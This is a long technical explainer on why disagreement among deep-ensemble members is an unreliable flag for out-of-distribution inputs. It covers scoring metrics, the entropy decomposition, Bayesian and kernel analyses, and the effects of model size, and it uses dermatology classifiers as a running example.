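# Why Ensemble Disagreement Is an Unreliable Flag for Out-of-Distribution Inputs, and What Missed Inputs Can Cause

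## How a group of models is used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Ensemble disagreement is a method for detecting inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. Developers train several models on the same task, run all of them on each new input, and treat the input as unfamiliar when the predictions differ by more than a set amount.

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses 14,427 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six common conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough to train on. Another 199 conditions were rarer, some with a single case. Suppose a clinic trains five classifiers (models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes) on the 26 common conditions, and then a patient arrives with one of the other 199. Each classifier must still return one of the 26, so all five will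 be wrong. If one returns eczema, another acne and a third psoriasis, their disagreement suggests that the case may be unfamiliar, and the clinic can refer it to a dermatologist. If all five return eczema, the clinic gets no such warning.

(The clinic is a simplification. Roy and colleagues also trained five-member groups, but they gave the models some rare conditions as known outliers and averaged the members' estimates that a case was an outlier.)

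### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Distribution shift means a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of data shift. Semantic shift introduces new categories, as when a car's vision system encounters a bicycle but has no class for bicycles. Covariate shift changes the input but keeps the same categories, as when the system has to work at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), stays fixed, and semantic shift as a change in which the new labels do not overlap with the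 training labels. In the clinic, a rare disease is a semantic shift, and eczema under an unusual lamp is a covariate shift.

Papers differ on whether covariate-shifted inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them, but classifiers can fail to. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* describes models deliberately trained on slides from only one centre as a test. They scored 1.0 on that centre's validation slides, but between 0.63 and 0.69 on slides from elsewhere, where laboratories stained the tissue differently (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For safety purposes, the broad definition of OOD, which includes both kinds of shift, is more useful.

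Researchers also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training data. *COOkeD* uses "near-OOD" for data that differ from the training data only in their classes, and "far-OOD" for data that also look different. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Berger, Paschali and colleagues trained a classifier to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then gave it chest X-rays showing fractures, which are near-OOD. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes a far-OOD case, in which a chest X-ray classifier receives an X-ray of a knee and labels it as lung disease. Far-OOD inputs are easier to detect. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors rely heavily on covariate shift even when they are meant to find new classes, so they can reject a familiar object in an unfamiliar style.

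A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the photographs to which it assigns 80% confidence. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 30% of a clinic's patients have eczema, a classifier that answers "eczema, 30%" for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which patients have it. Calibration also doesn't necessarily carry over to new data. When a photograph shows a disease the classifier has no label for, every answer it can give is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

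### The procedure

The usual method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Developers train M copies of one neural-network design on the same training set, with M = 5 as the recommended default. Each copy's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) start at different random values, and each copy is trained on the examples in a different random order. Together the copies form a deep ensemble, and each copy is called a member.

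Every member trains on all the data. Older ensemble methods often gave each member its own random resample, but drawing N examples with replacement from a set of N leaves out any given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% when N is large. Each member would then learn from only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made performance worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. The ensemble has five members mostly to limit computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classification error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

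All the models in the ensemble process the same input, and each returns a probability for every class. A formula, commonly variance or mutual information, turns the spread among their answers into a single disagreement score. The flag compares this score with a threshold, following the general rule that Xia and Bouganis (2022) give in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Under that rule, an input x with uncertainty score U(x) is treated as out-of-distribution (OOD) if U(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, and as in-distribution otherwise.

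Developers don't know in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, so they set the threshold t using in-distribution data. They hold back some ordinary inputs, compute a score for each, and choose the value of t that lets most of them pass. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives 95% as a typical share. No member should have trained on the held-back inputs, because members that have fitted the same labels will agree more closely on those examples than on new ones.

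The threshold for flagging an input can also be based on data from outside the model. *AI in the Loop* describes a workflow for outlining organs and tumours in scans that compares the outlines from several sub-models. It takes its threshold from published figures on how much human observers differ among themselves, and flags a scan when the sub-models' outlines match each other less well than human observers' outlines do.

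Choosing a threshold sets the rate of false alarms on familiar inputs, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs that get flagged. The common conditions made up about 80% of the skin cases in the collection that Roy and colleagues drew from. Out of 1,000 such patients, 800 would have a common condition, and a threshold that passes 95% of common cases would wrongly flag about 40 of them. It might flag 180 of the 200 patients with rare conditions, or only 20. The threshold can't be used to predict which, because it was set without rare cases.

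Moving the threshold has a price too. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports on a classifier trained on melanomas and ordinary moles and then tested on two kinds of keratosis absent from its training. Its confidence on the keratoses was lower than on moles but similar to its confidence on melanomas. A cut-off strict enough to reject most keratoses would have rejected many melanomas along with them. (The test used confidence scores and not disagreement, but the trade-off is the same.)

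A flagged input triggers a fallback. Roy and colleagues have the model abstain and defer to a clinician. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention passing the input to a human or a simpler model. A machine that acts in the physical world might stop. If an input isn't flagged, the system acts on the ensemble's averaged prediction.

### Scoring a flag

A flag can miss an OOD input by treating it as ordinary, or raise a false alarm by marking an in-distribution input as OOD. Missed inputs can result from false agreement, in which two or more models make the same mistake and so don't disagree.

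Two measures dominate the literature. One is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance over every possible threshold. For a disagreement score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn in-distribution input, with ties counting half. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the equivalent definition for scores that are higher for in-distribution inputs. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good value does not mean that anyone has found a good threshold. Berger and colleagues make this point about deployment, where someone has to choose one.

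The other figure, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), does fix a threshold, but its meaning depends on which inputs are called "positive". If in-distribution inputs are positive, the threshold lets 95% of them pass, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass and are therefore missed. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, uses this definition, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that are falsely flagged. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) uses this second definition and notes that some papers never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch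 between the two definitions without explanation.

The two conventions for FPR@95 can give very different values for the same detector. In a simple example, ordinary inputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the OOD inputs score above 1, and the other half have the same spread of scores as ordinary inputs. A threshold of 0.95 passes 95% of ordinary inputs and misses 47.5% of the OOD ones, so FPR@95 is 47.5% under one convention. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.1, which flags 90% of ordinary inputs, so FPR@95 is 90% under the other. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

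### Where the method came from

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, put their paper online in December 2016 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. At the time, the accepted way to measure a network's uncertainty was to use a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of values. Such networks were slow to train and hard to implement. Training five ordinary networks was faster and easier, and the five could run in parallel.

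"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" tests an ensemble on unfamiliar inputs by training it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then showing it images of letters. The paper measures the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. On letters, the entropy rose as the ensemble grew, and it rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. Uncertainty was also higher on unseen classes after training on house numbers and testing on photographs of objects, and after training on dogs and testing on everything else in ImageNet.

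Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made little use of disagreement itself. They defined it in a footnote and used it to pick out the images on which the networks differed most and least. The entropy of the averaged prediction can be high because the networks differ or because each of them is unsure, so these experiments support averaging more directly than they support using disagreement as a flag.

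The members of an ensemble share a design and a training set, so it was unclear why different random starts would make them differ in any useful way. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied this question in *Deep Ensembles*, mostly with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared snapshots from within one training run, variants made by perturbing one trained network, and networks trained from separate random starts. Snapshots and variants could have very different weights and still make similar predictions. Networks from separate starts reached similar accuracy but made clearly different predictions. They describe each start as finding its own "mode", a distinct function from inputs to outputs.

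The difference grew on unfamiliar data. On images of house numbers, the divergence between networks from independent starts (how far apart their predicted probabilities were) was 0.384. It was 0.153 for snapshots within one run, and ranged from 0.034 to 0.155 for three kinds of variant made from one trained network. Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately, and found that both add variety but the starting weights add more.

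This is good evidence that random starts beat the alternatives that need less compute, but weaker evidence that disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs, because the figure of 0.384 pools a whole dataset and a flag has to work on one image at a time. Fort and colleagues also calculated how much two networks of a given accuracy would differ if their predictions were uncorrelated, and even the independent networks differed less than that. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey from July 2026, still calls deep ensembles the gold standard.

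### The argument for the flag

The case for relying on disagreement as a safety measure comes down to four premises:

1. The training data do not constrain the members' predictions on an OOD input.
2. Members that the data do not constrain make different predictions.
3. The difference is large enough to exceed the threshold.
4. The fallback then prevents the harm that acting on the prediction would have caused.

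The ensemble does not flag an input if any of the first three fails for it. If only the fourth fails, the ensemble flags the input, but the harm still happens.

A simple example makes the first premise plausible. Suppose the training data are three points on the line y = x, at x = 0, 1 and 2. The line fits them perfectly, but so does every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 5 the line gives 5, the curve with c = 0.1 gives 11, and the curve with c = −0.1 gives −1. The data give no reason to prefer any of these predictions. A neural network is far more flexible than a cubic, and its training penalises errors only on the training examples. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from March 2023, makes the same point that there are generally no constraints on what a model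 predicts away from the training data.

The second premise requires something to make the members differ, and the random starts are supposed to do that by giving each network, in effect, its own value of c. Besides the divergence figures from Fort and colleagues, evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained five networks of one design on ImageNet and got accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. When they mapped the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of separately trained networks, all the networks sat in low-loss regions for familiar data but in very different regions for OOD data. Xia and Bouganis, who test the idea on large image collections, describe it as an existing intuition that people tend to demonstrate on small, low-dimensional problems. The explainer demonstrates it in two dimensions and warns that the effect depends heavily on the kind of model.

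The third premise requires only modest disagreement. The members learned to reproduce the same labels, so they mostly agree on ordinary inputs, and a threshold set on those inputs will be low. Agreement by chance also looks unlikely. If five classifiers each picked one of 26 skin conditions at random, all five would agree about once in 457,000 cases. Even if the photograph left only three plausible conditions, they would all agree once in 81 cases. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that the classifiers pick independently.

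The fourth premise depends on the fallback having an option the ensemble lacks. A dermatologist can consider diagnoses outside the 26, or order a biopsy. Gillis and Trappenberg write that when a model's output shows high uncertainty, a person can step in before anyone makes a decision, whereas a confident wrong answer may go unquestioned.

### Unfamiliar, disputed, wrongly handled, harmful

The argument for using disagreement as a flag moves from an input being unfamiliar to its being disputed, and then to harm being prevented. The flag responds only to whether an input is disputed, meaning that its disagreement score exceeds the threshold. This is easy to confuse with whether the input is unfamiliar (it comes from outside the training distribution), wrongly handled (the system gives the wrong output for it), or harmful (what the system does with it causes damage).

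The models in an ensemble can agree on an unfamiliar input. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, its models agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1 and so most closely resembled the training data. Their answer was wrong, because no digit is a correct answer for a letter.

A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained classifiers to identify the part of the fetus shown in an ultrasound image and tested them on images from another site. Accuracy fell, but an unfamiliar image that still gets the right label does not harm a diagnosis. They also built detectors from models trained to recognise the scanner. These detectors were better at spotting images from other sites but worse at indicating when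 the main classifier should abstain. They suggest this is because a classifier does not necessarily fail on a different dataset.

*ImageNet-OOD* makes a related distinction between two goals for a detector, finding new classes and finding failures, and a flag can do well at one and badly at the other. In *AI in the Loop*, the kidney scans on which the sub-models agreed least tended to be difficult cases from the hospital's own data rather than corrupted images. Flagging these scans counts as a false alarm under the definitions above, though a radiologist might well find the flags useful.

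A classifier can mishandle an unfamiliar input without causing much harm. Roy and colleagues rated each rare skin condition as low, medium or high risk, based on the worst that could happen if it went untreated. If a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar low-risk rash for eczema, the patient may lose little more than the price of a cream, unless the eczema treatment is itself harmful. The same mistake on a high-risk condition could delay urgent treatment, yet the disagreement score could be identical in both cases.

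## What a disagreement score measures

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives probability p(y) to each class y, the entropy of its prediction is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0, and one that splits it evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the part of the averaged prediction's entropy that comes from differences between the ensemble members rather than from each member's own uncertainty.

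### Splitting the uncertainty

Let p₁ to p_M be the members' predictions for one input, and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y).

Replacing the first p̄(y) with the mean of the members' probabilities gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log₂ p̄(y).

Since log₂ p̄(y) equals log₂ p_m(y) − log₂ [p_m(y)/p̄(y)], the sum splits in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

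The left side is the total entropy, and the first term on the right is the members' average entropy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a member's prediction is from the average and is zero only when the two are identical. The last term is the mutual information between a member picked at random and a class drawn from that member's prediction. It is the number of bits of information the class provides about which member was picked, and it is zero if all the members make the same prediction.

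Variance splits in the same way when models predict a number. If member m predicts a mean μ_m with noise variance σ_m², the variance of the pooled prediction is (1/M) Σ (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ̄², which equals the average of the σ_m² plus the variance of the μ_m. Suppose two models forecast 19 and 21 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 2, half of it from disagreement. If both forecast 20 degrees with a variance of 2, the total is still 2, but none of it comes from disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, connects disagreement variance to mutual information, which for roughly normal predictions with equal noise is at most ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the disagreement variance divided by the noise variance. For the forecasts of 19 and 21, this limit is half a bit. The two scores can diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails.

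### Three worked cases

Suppose two models classify skin photographs as eczema or psoriasis, and are given a photograph of a different disease. The table gives three possible pairs of predictions, with entropies in bits.

| Probability of eczema from each model | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
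| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

When the two models output 0.9 and 0.1, each is fairly confident and they contradict each other, which a disagreement flag can detect. When both output 0.5, both are completely uncertain, but the disagreement score is zero because their outputs match. The variance of the two probabilities is 0.16 in the first row and, like the score, zero in the other two.

Total entropy also flags the pair of 0.5s, because it is 1 bit there, just as it is for 0.9 and 0.1. But it flags familiar photographs that are ambiguous too, such as one of a rash that could be either disease. For this reason, D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, measure disagreement alone.

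An ordinary photograph of eczema can produce the same pair of 0.99s as the unfamiliar photograph. Any score computed from the output probabilities is then equal for both, so a threshold that flags the unfamiliar photograph also flags the ordinary one. To tell them apart, a detector needs other information, such as the image or the network's internal values. These values include the raw scores that the network computes for each class and then normalises into probabilities. Raw scores of 4.6 and 0 give a probability of about 0.99, and so do 14.6 and 10. Xia and Bouganis average energy, a measure computed from the raw scores, over the members of an ensemble. This can help only if unfamiliar inputs produce different raw scores from ordinary ones.

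### Why unsure models have little room to disagree

Total entropy cannot exceed log₂ C, where C is the number of classes. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, so it cannot exceed log₂ C minus the average entropy, and models can disagree strongly only if they are confident. For example, if two models choosing between two classes have an average entropy of 0.9 bits, their mutual information is at most 0.1 bits.

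Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information did worse than a single network's entropy on most of their large image collections. They attribute this to their networks tending to be individually unsure about OOD images, which kept disagreement low. Mutual information did best on ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that a trained network labels confidently. They suggest that the ensemble members were also confident on these images, so their predictions could conflict.

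Andreas Kirsch (2021) had raised a related problem in an informal note. Ideally, a classifier gives every class the same probability when an input is unfamiliar, and some developers train classifiers on outliers to encourage this. If every member of an ensemble learns to do it, they all make the same prediction and the mutual information is zero. Improving the members' predictions on unfamiliar inputs can therefore make disagreement less reliable for flagging those inputs.

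The size of the ensemble also limits the score. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of two numbers, the number of classes and the number of members. Five members classifying 26 skin conditions can therefore reach at most 2.32 bits (log₂ 5), not 4.70 (log₂ 26). A small ensemble underestimates, on average, the disagreement that a very large one would show. A developer who expands an ensemble from five members to ten should therefore set the threshold again.

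### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. If eczema and psoriasis sometimes look identical in a photograph, more photographs won't help tell them apart, though a biopsy might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance because the training set contained only a few cases of psoriasis. Researchers commonly treat the average entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. An OOD input should then have high mutual information, because the models were trained on little or no data like it.

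This interpretation fails when the members lack the same knowledge. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the average entropy includes any epistemic uncertainty that all the members share. Its example is a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word with its overall frequency. Such a model is calibrated but nearly useless, like the classifier that answers "eczema, 30%" for everyone. Ten such models would agree completely, so the decomposition would count all of their ignorance as noise in the data. When two models both answer 0.99 for a disease they have never seen, neither term reflects their ignorance.

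Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead divide the members' average loss into three parts. The first is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The second, which they call visible, disappears when the members' predictions are pooled. The third, which they call invisible, is whatever else remains after pooling, including the errors that the members share. Measuring the invisible part requires the correct answers, or at least an estimate of the unavoidable loss, so it doesn't help with a single new input.

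### The Bayesian reading and its dependence on the prior

The theoretical case for using disagreement comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability it gives to the training data. The results, rescaled to sum to one, form the posterior. Models drawn from the posterior all explain the data reasonably well. Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning which model is right. Kirsch describes ensemble members as approximate draws from a posterior, because random starts and noisy training spread them out and the usual training penalty on large weights acts as a prior.

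Even exact draws from a posterior can agree about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a prior that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. A little data generated by g rules out h. Every draw from the posterior is then g, so the draws agree everywhere, including at inputs far from the data.

The earlier example of three training points on the line y = x shows how much disagreement depends on the prior. The curves y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) all fit the points perfectly, so the data give no information about c. At x = 5 the extra term is 60c. If the prior gives c a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions there have a standard deviation of 6, and if it gives 0.01, they have 0.6. A prior that allows only straight lines produces no spread. If the prior instead contains the curves y = x + c·sin(πx), these also fit all three points, but they disagree most at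 x = 0.5, between two training points, and agree exactly at x = 5, x = 50 and every other whole number.

Some priors do make the spread grow with distance from the data, as a flag needs. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. For the radial basis function kernel, this correlation is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is a chosen length. After one noise-free observation, the variance of the predictions at distance d from the observed point is 1 − exp(−d²/l²), which is 0 at that point, 0.63 at distance l and 0.98 at distance 2l.

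D'Angelo and Henning found that common neural networks do not have this property. They studied infinitely wide networks, which correspond to Gaussian processes and allow exact Bayesian inference, so poor approximation cannot explain the result. For networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), the kernel did not behave like a measure of distance. After training on 1,000 images of two digits, the model gave a much higher spread for one new image of those digits than for one image of clothing. These were the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain piece of clothing, so they show that the ranges overlap but not how often a flag would fail. In a separate test on one-dimensional data, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors on its weights, but the two priors gave very different spreads away from the data.

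Making models more accurate can also make their disagreement less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning generated data with a repeating pattern and compared the radial basis function kernel with a kernel that assumes repetition. The repeating kernel had about half the average test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error margins), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. An assumption that lets models predict beyond their data also makes them agree there. Their agreement is justified if the pattern continues, but if it stops, they will all be wrong and still agree.

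### How the randomness of training shapes the spread

Ensemble members come from ordinary training with different random seeds, so their spread depends on what the seeds change. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse this for very wide networks, where a fairly simple formula describes the result of training. The prediction at an input x is

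f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_i q_i(x) [y_i − f₀(x_i)].

Here f₀ is the network's random output before training, and y_i is the label, or correct answer, for training input x_i. The weight q_i(x) sets how much correcting the error at x_i changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network, these weights are the same for every seed. The members then differ only in f₀(x) − Σ_i q_i(x) f₀(x_i), the part of the initial random output that training did not correct. This part is zero at the training inputs. The labels y_i do not appear in this expression, so in this limit the spread depends on the network's design and the training inputs but not on the labels.

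In networks of finite width, the weights q_i also vary from seed to seed, which adds a second source of spread. Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 small networks on a two-dimensional problem and separated the two sources. The spread from the initial outputs varied with an input's distance from the training points, and the spread from the weights varied with the input's direction from the origin.

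Ensemble members can agree on an input far from the training data if it lies in the same direction as a training input. For example, multiplying the input of a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each unit) by 100 multiplies its output by exactly 100, whatever its weights are. If every member of an ensemble of such networks has learned to output 1 for some training input, every member will output 100 when that input is multiplied by 100. They will agree just as perfectly however far the input is scaled up. Most networks have bias terms, so their agreement would not be exact.

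Kobayashi and colleagues also removed one source of randomness at a time and measured OOD detection by AUROC. With small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only the randomness in the initial outputs lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.557 to 0.455. With networks trained on handwritten digits, the same change raised the AUROC for detecting clothing from 0.974 to 0.988. Accuracy also shifted by a few points, so the change in randomness may not explain all of the difference in AUROC. In a larger network trained with the standard classification loss, the changes in AUROC were all below 0.01. How the members were randomised can affect the flag, but the effect may be small in practice.

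Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. A trained model depends on both its random seed and the examples that happened to be in its training set. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. To estimate both effects, Jain and Bates randomly reweighted the training examples to imitate collecting a new training set, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 ensembles of 25 networks each.

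The seeds contributed more uncertainty than the choice of data on all four datasets. Data uncertainty was about 11% as large as seed uncertainty on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on skin lesions, a dataset with only 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble ranked inputs almost exactly as the seed component did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

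That conclusion has less support for OOD inputs. Their theory assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities, and no setting can do so for a disease missing from the list of labels. Their experiments also compare uncertainty estimates only on the datasets' own test examples, where the training data are still a good guide.

They also derive a formula showing that mutual information depends on the true probability as well as on how much predictions vary. With two classes and plenty of data, it is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives about 25 times as much mutual information when p is 0.99 as when p is 0.5.

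Models that share part of their training disagree less, even though the data stay the same. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that shared their early training and then continued separately. Their fitted formula implies that models sharing the first half of training disagree about 63% less than fully separate models.

### Why larger models disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger models disagreed less about new inputs, although they can fit the same data in more ways and so might be expected to disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the number of training examples. On digits, mutual information, the measure of disagreement, fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data,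 where they had expected a peak. They named this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Monte Carlo dropout showed broadly the same pattern.

The hole affected OOD detection. For large CIFAR-10 networks trained on few examples, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so house numbers tended to have lower disagreement scores than familiar images. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many examples, which the hole does not explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many examples, the combination closest to normal practice.

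Kirsch's explanation is that a large network already behaves like an ensemble. When many models are divided into groups, the groups' averages become more alike as the groups grow, just as the averages of large samples do. The total disagreement equals the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, and the between-group part shrinks towards zero. Kirsch demonstrated this by regrouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Mutual information between the groups fell on images of house numbers, and OOD detection slowly got worse. A wide network may average over many internal parts in the same way, which would make an ensemble of wide networks effectively an ensemble of ensembles.

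Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits at widths from 1 to 128 times a base size. As width increased, the average disagreement score (mutual information) fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on clothing, while accuracy stayed between 98% and 99%. But the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose from 0.824 to 0.848, and the average score on clothing went from about 6 times the score on digits to about 12 times. Lower disagreement therefore need not harm detection, but a threshold set on the narrower networks would miss more of the clothing if it were reused on the wider ones.

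Kirsch found some direct evidence for hidden ensembles by extracting ten sub-networks from a single wide network. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. But the extracted group was worse at OOD detection than the original network's entropy, and Kirsch says the results do not prove the explanation. Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, which would remove disagreement. This conflicts with the formula from Kobayashi and colleagues, in which the uncorrected part of the initial random output remains at any width.

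Later work offers other explanations. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to ensembles being poor approximations of the posterior, rather than to mutual information itself, and proposes a different training loss. Christensen and colleagues show that part of the problem is arithmetic. With two classes and an averaged prediction of 0.95, the total entropy is 0.286 bits. The mutual information of a two-member ensemble can then be at most 0.052 bits, or 18% of the total, which happens when one member is certain and the other gives 0.9. A ten-member ensemble can reach 0.186 bits, or 65%, when nine members are certain and the tenth gives 0.5. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where a small ensemble can't show much disagreement.

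Christensen and colleagues tested this with image networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, treating three classes of each dataset as OOD. As the networks grew, average entropy and mutual information both fell, and mutual information's share of their total dropped to about 20%. OOD detection still improved, as it had in Kirsch's experiment with digits. Average entropy often detected OOD inputs better than mutual information did.

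Low disagreement is more harmful in networks that process graphs, such as maps of road sensors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained ensemble members made very similar predictions even under covariate shift, where their errors grew. This happened in standard networks, not just in very large ones.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between language models falls slowly with size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making the models ten times larger therefore multiplies disagreement by between 0.63 and 0.83. It multiplied the rest of the avoidable loss by between 0.47 and 0.68, so disagreement became a larger share of the avoidable loss. This is compatible with the falling share that Christensen and colleagues report, because they divide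 disagreement by total entropy, which includes noise in the data. How much the share grew is uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss.

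## Why separately trained models agree on inputs none has seen

Separately trained models can agree on an unfamiliar input because the ensemble is too small. Some training runs would have produced a model that disagrees, but none of the runs in this ensemble did, so adding models helps. The models can also agree because no training run would produce one that disagrees, in which case adding models does nothing.

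### How many members it takes to find a dissenter

Suppose 5% of training runs would produce a model that gives a different answer from the rest on a particular input. The members of an ensemble are independent draws from the possible runs, so the chance that an ensemble of five includes no such model is 0.95^5, or about 77%. For ten members the chance is 60%, and it takes 59 members to bring it below 5%. If only 1% of runs would produce such a model, it takes 299.

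Each dissenting member also raises the score less in a large ensemble. If every member assigns probability 1 to its answer, one dissenter among five members gives a mutual information of 0.72 bits, but one among 59 gives only 0.12. As the ensemble grows, the score for this input approaches about 0.29 bits, the entropy of a 95–5 split. A large ensemble therefore flags the input only if the threshold is below about 0.29 bits.

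The share of training runs that dissent varies from input to input. If 5% of runs would dissent on each of 50 OOD inputs and none would dissent on another 50, five members would disagree on about 11 of the 100 inputs, ten members on about 20, and 59 members on about 48. No ensemble, however large, would disagree on more than 50. In practice, nobody knows the split. If developers keep adding members and few new disagreements appear, dissent on the remaining inputs is rare or absent, but developers can't tell whether one run in a thousand would dissent or none would.

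### The same data and labels

Training data often constrain predictions on unfamiliar inputs, although the argument for the flag assumes they do not. In the formula from Kobayashi and colleagues for very wide networks, the part Σ_i q_i(x) y_i is the same for every member, and members differ only in what is left over from their random initializations.

That leftover matters less when the shared part is stronger. Suppose the shared part puts the raw score for eczema 5 points above the score for psoriasis, and the random starts move this gap by 1 point in either direction. The members then give eczema probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998, so they agree closely. If the shared part produces a gap of only 0.5 points, the same random shifts give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.82. A photograph of a new disease can easily resemble eczema enough to produce the larger gap.

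The members share their labels too, so if the people who labelled the training photographs made a systematic mistake, every member learns it.

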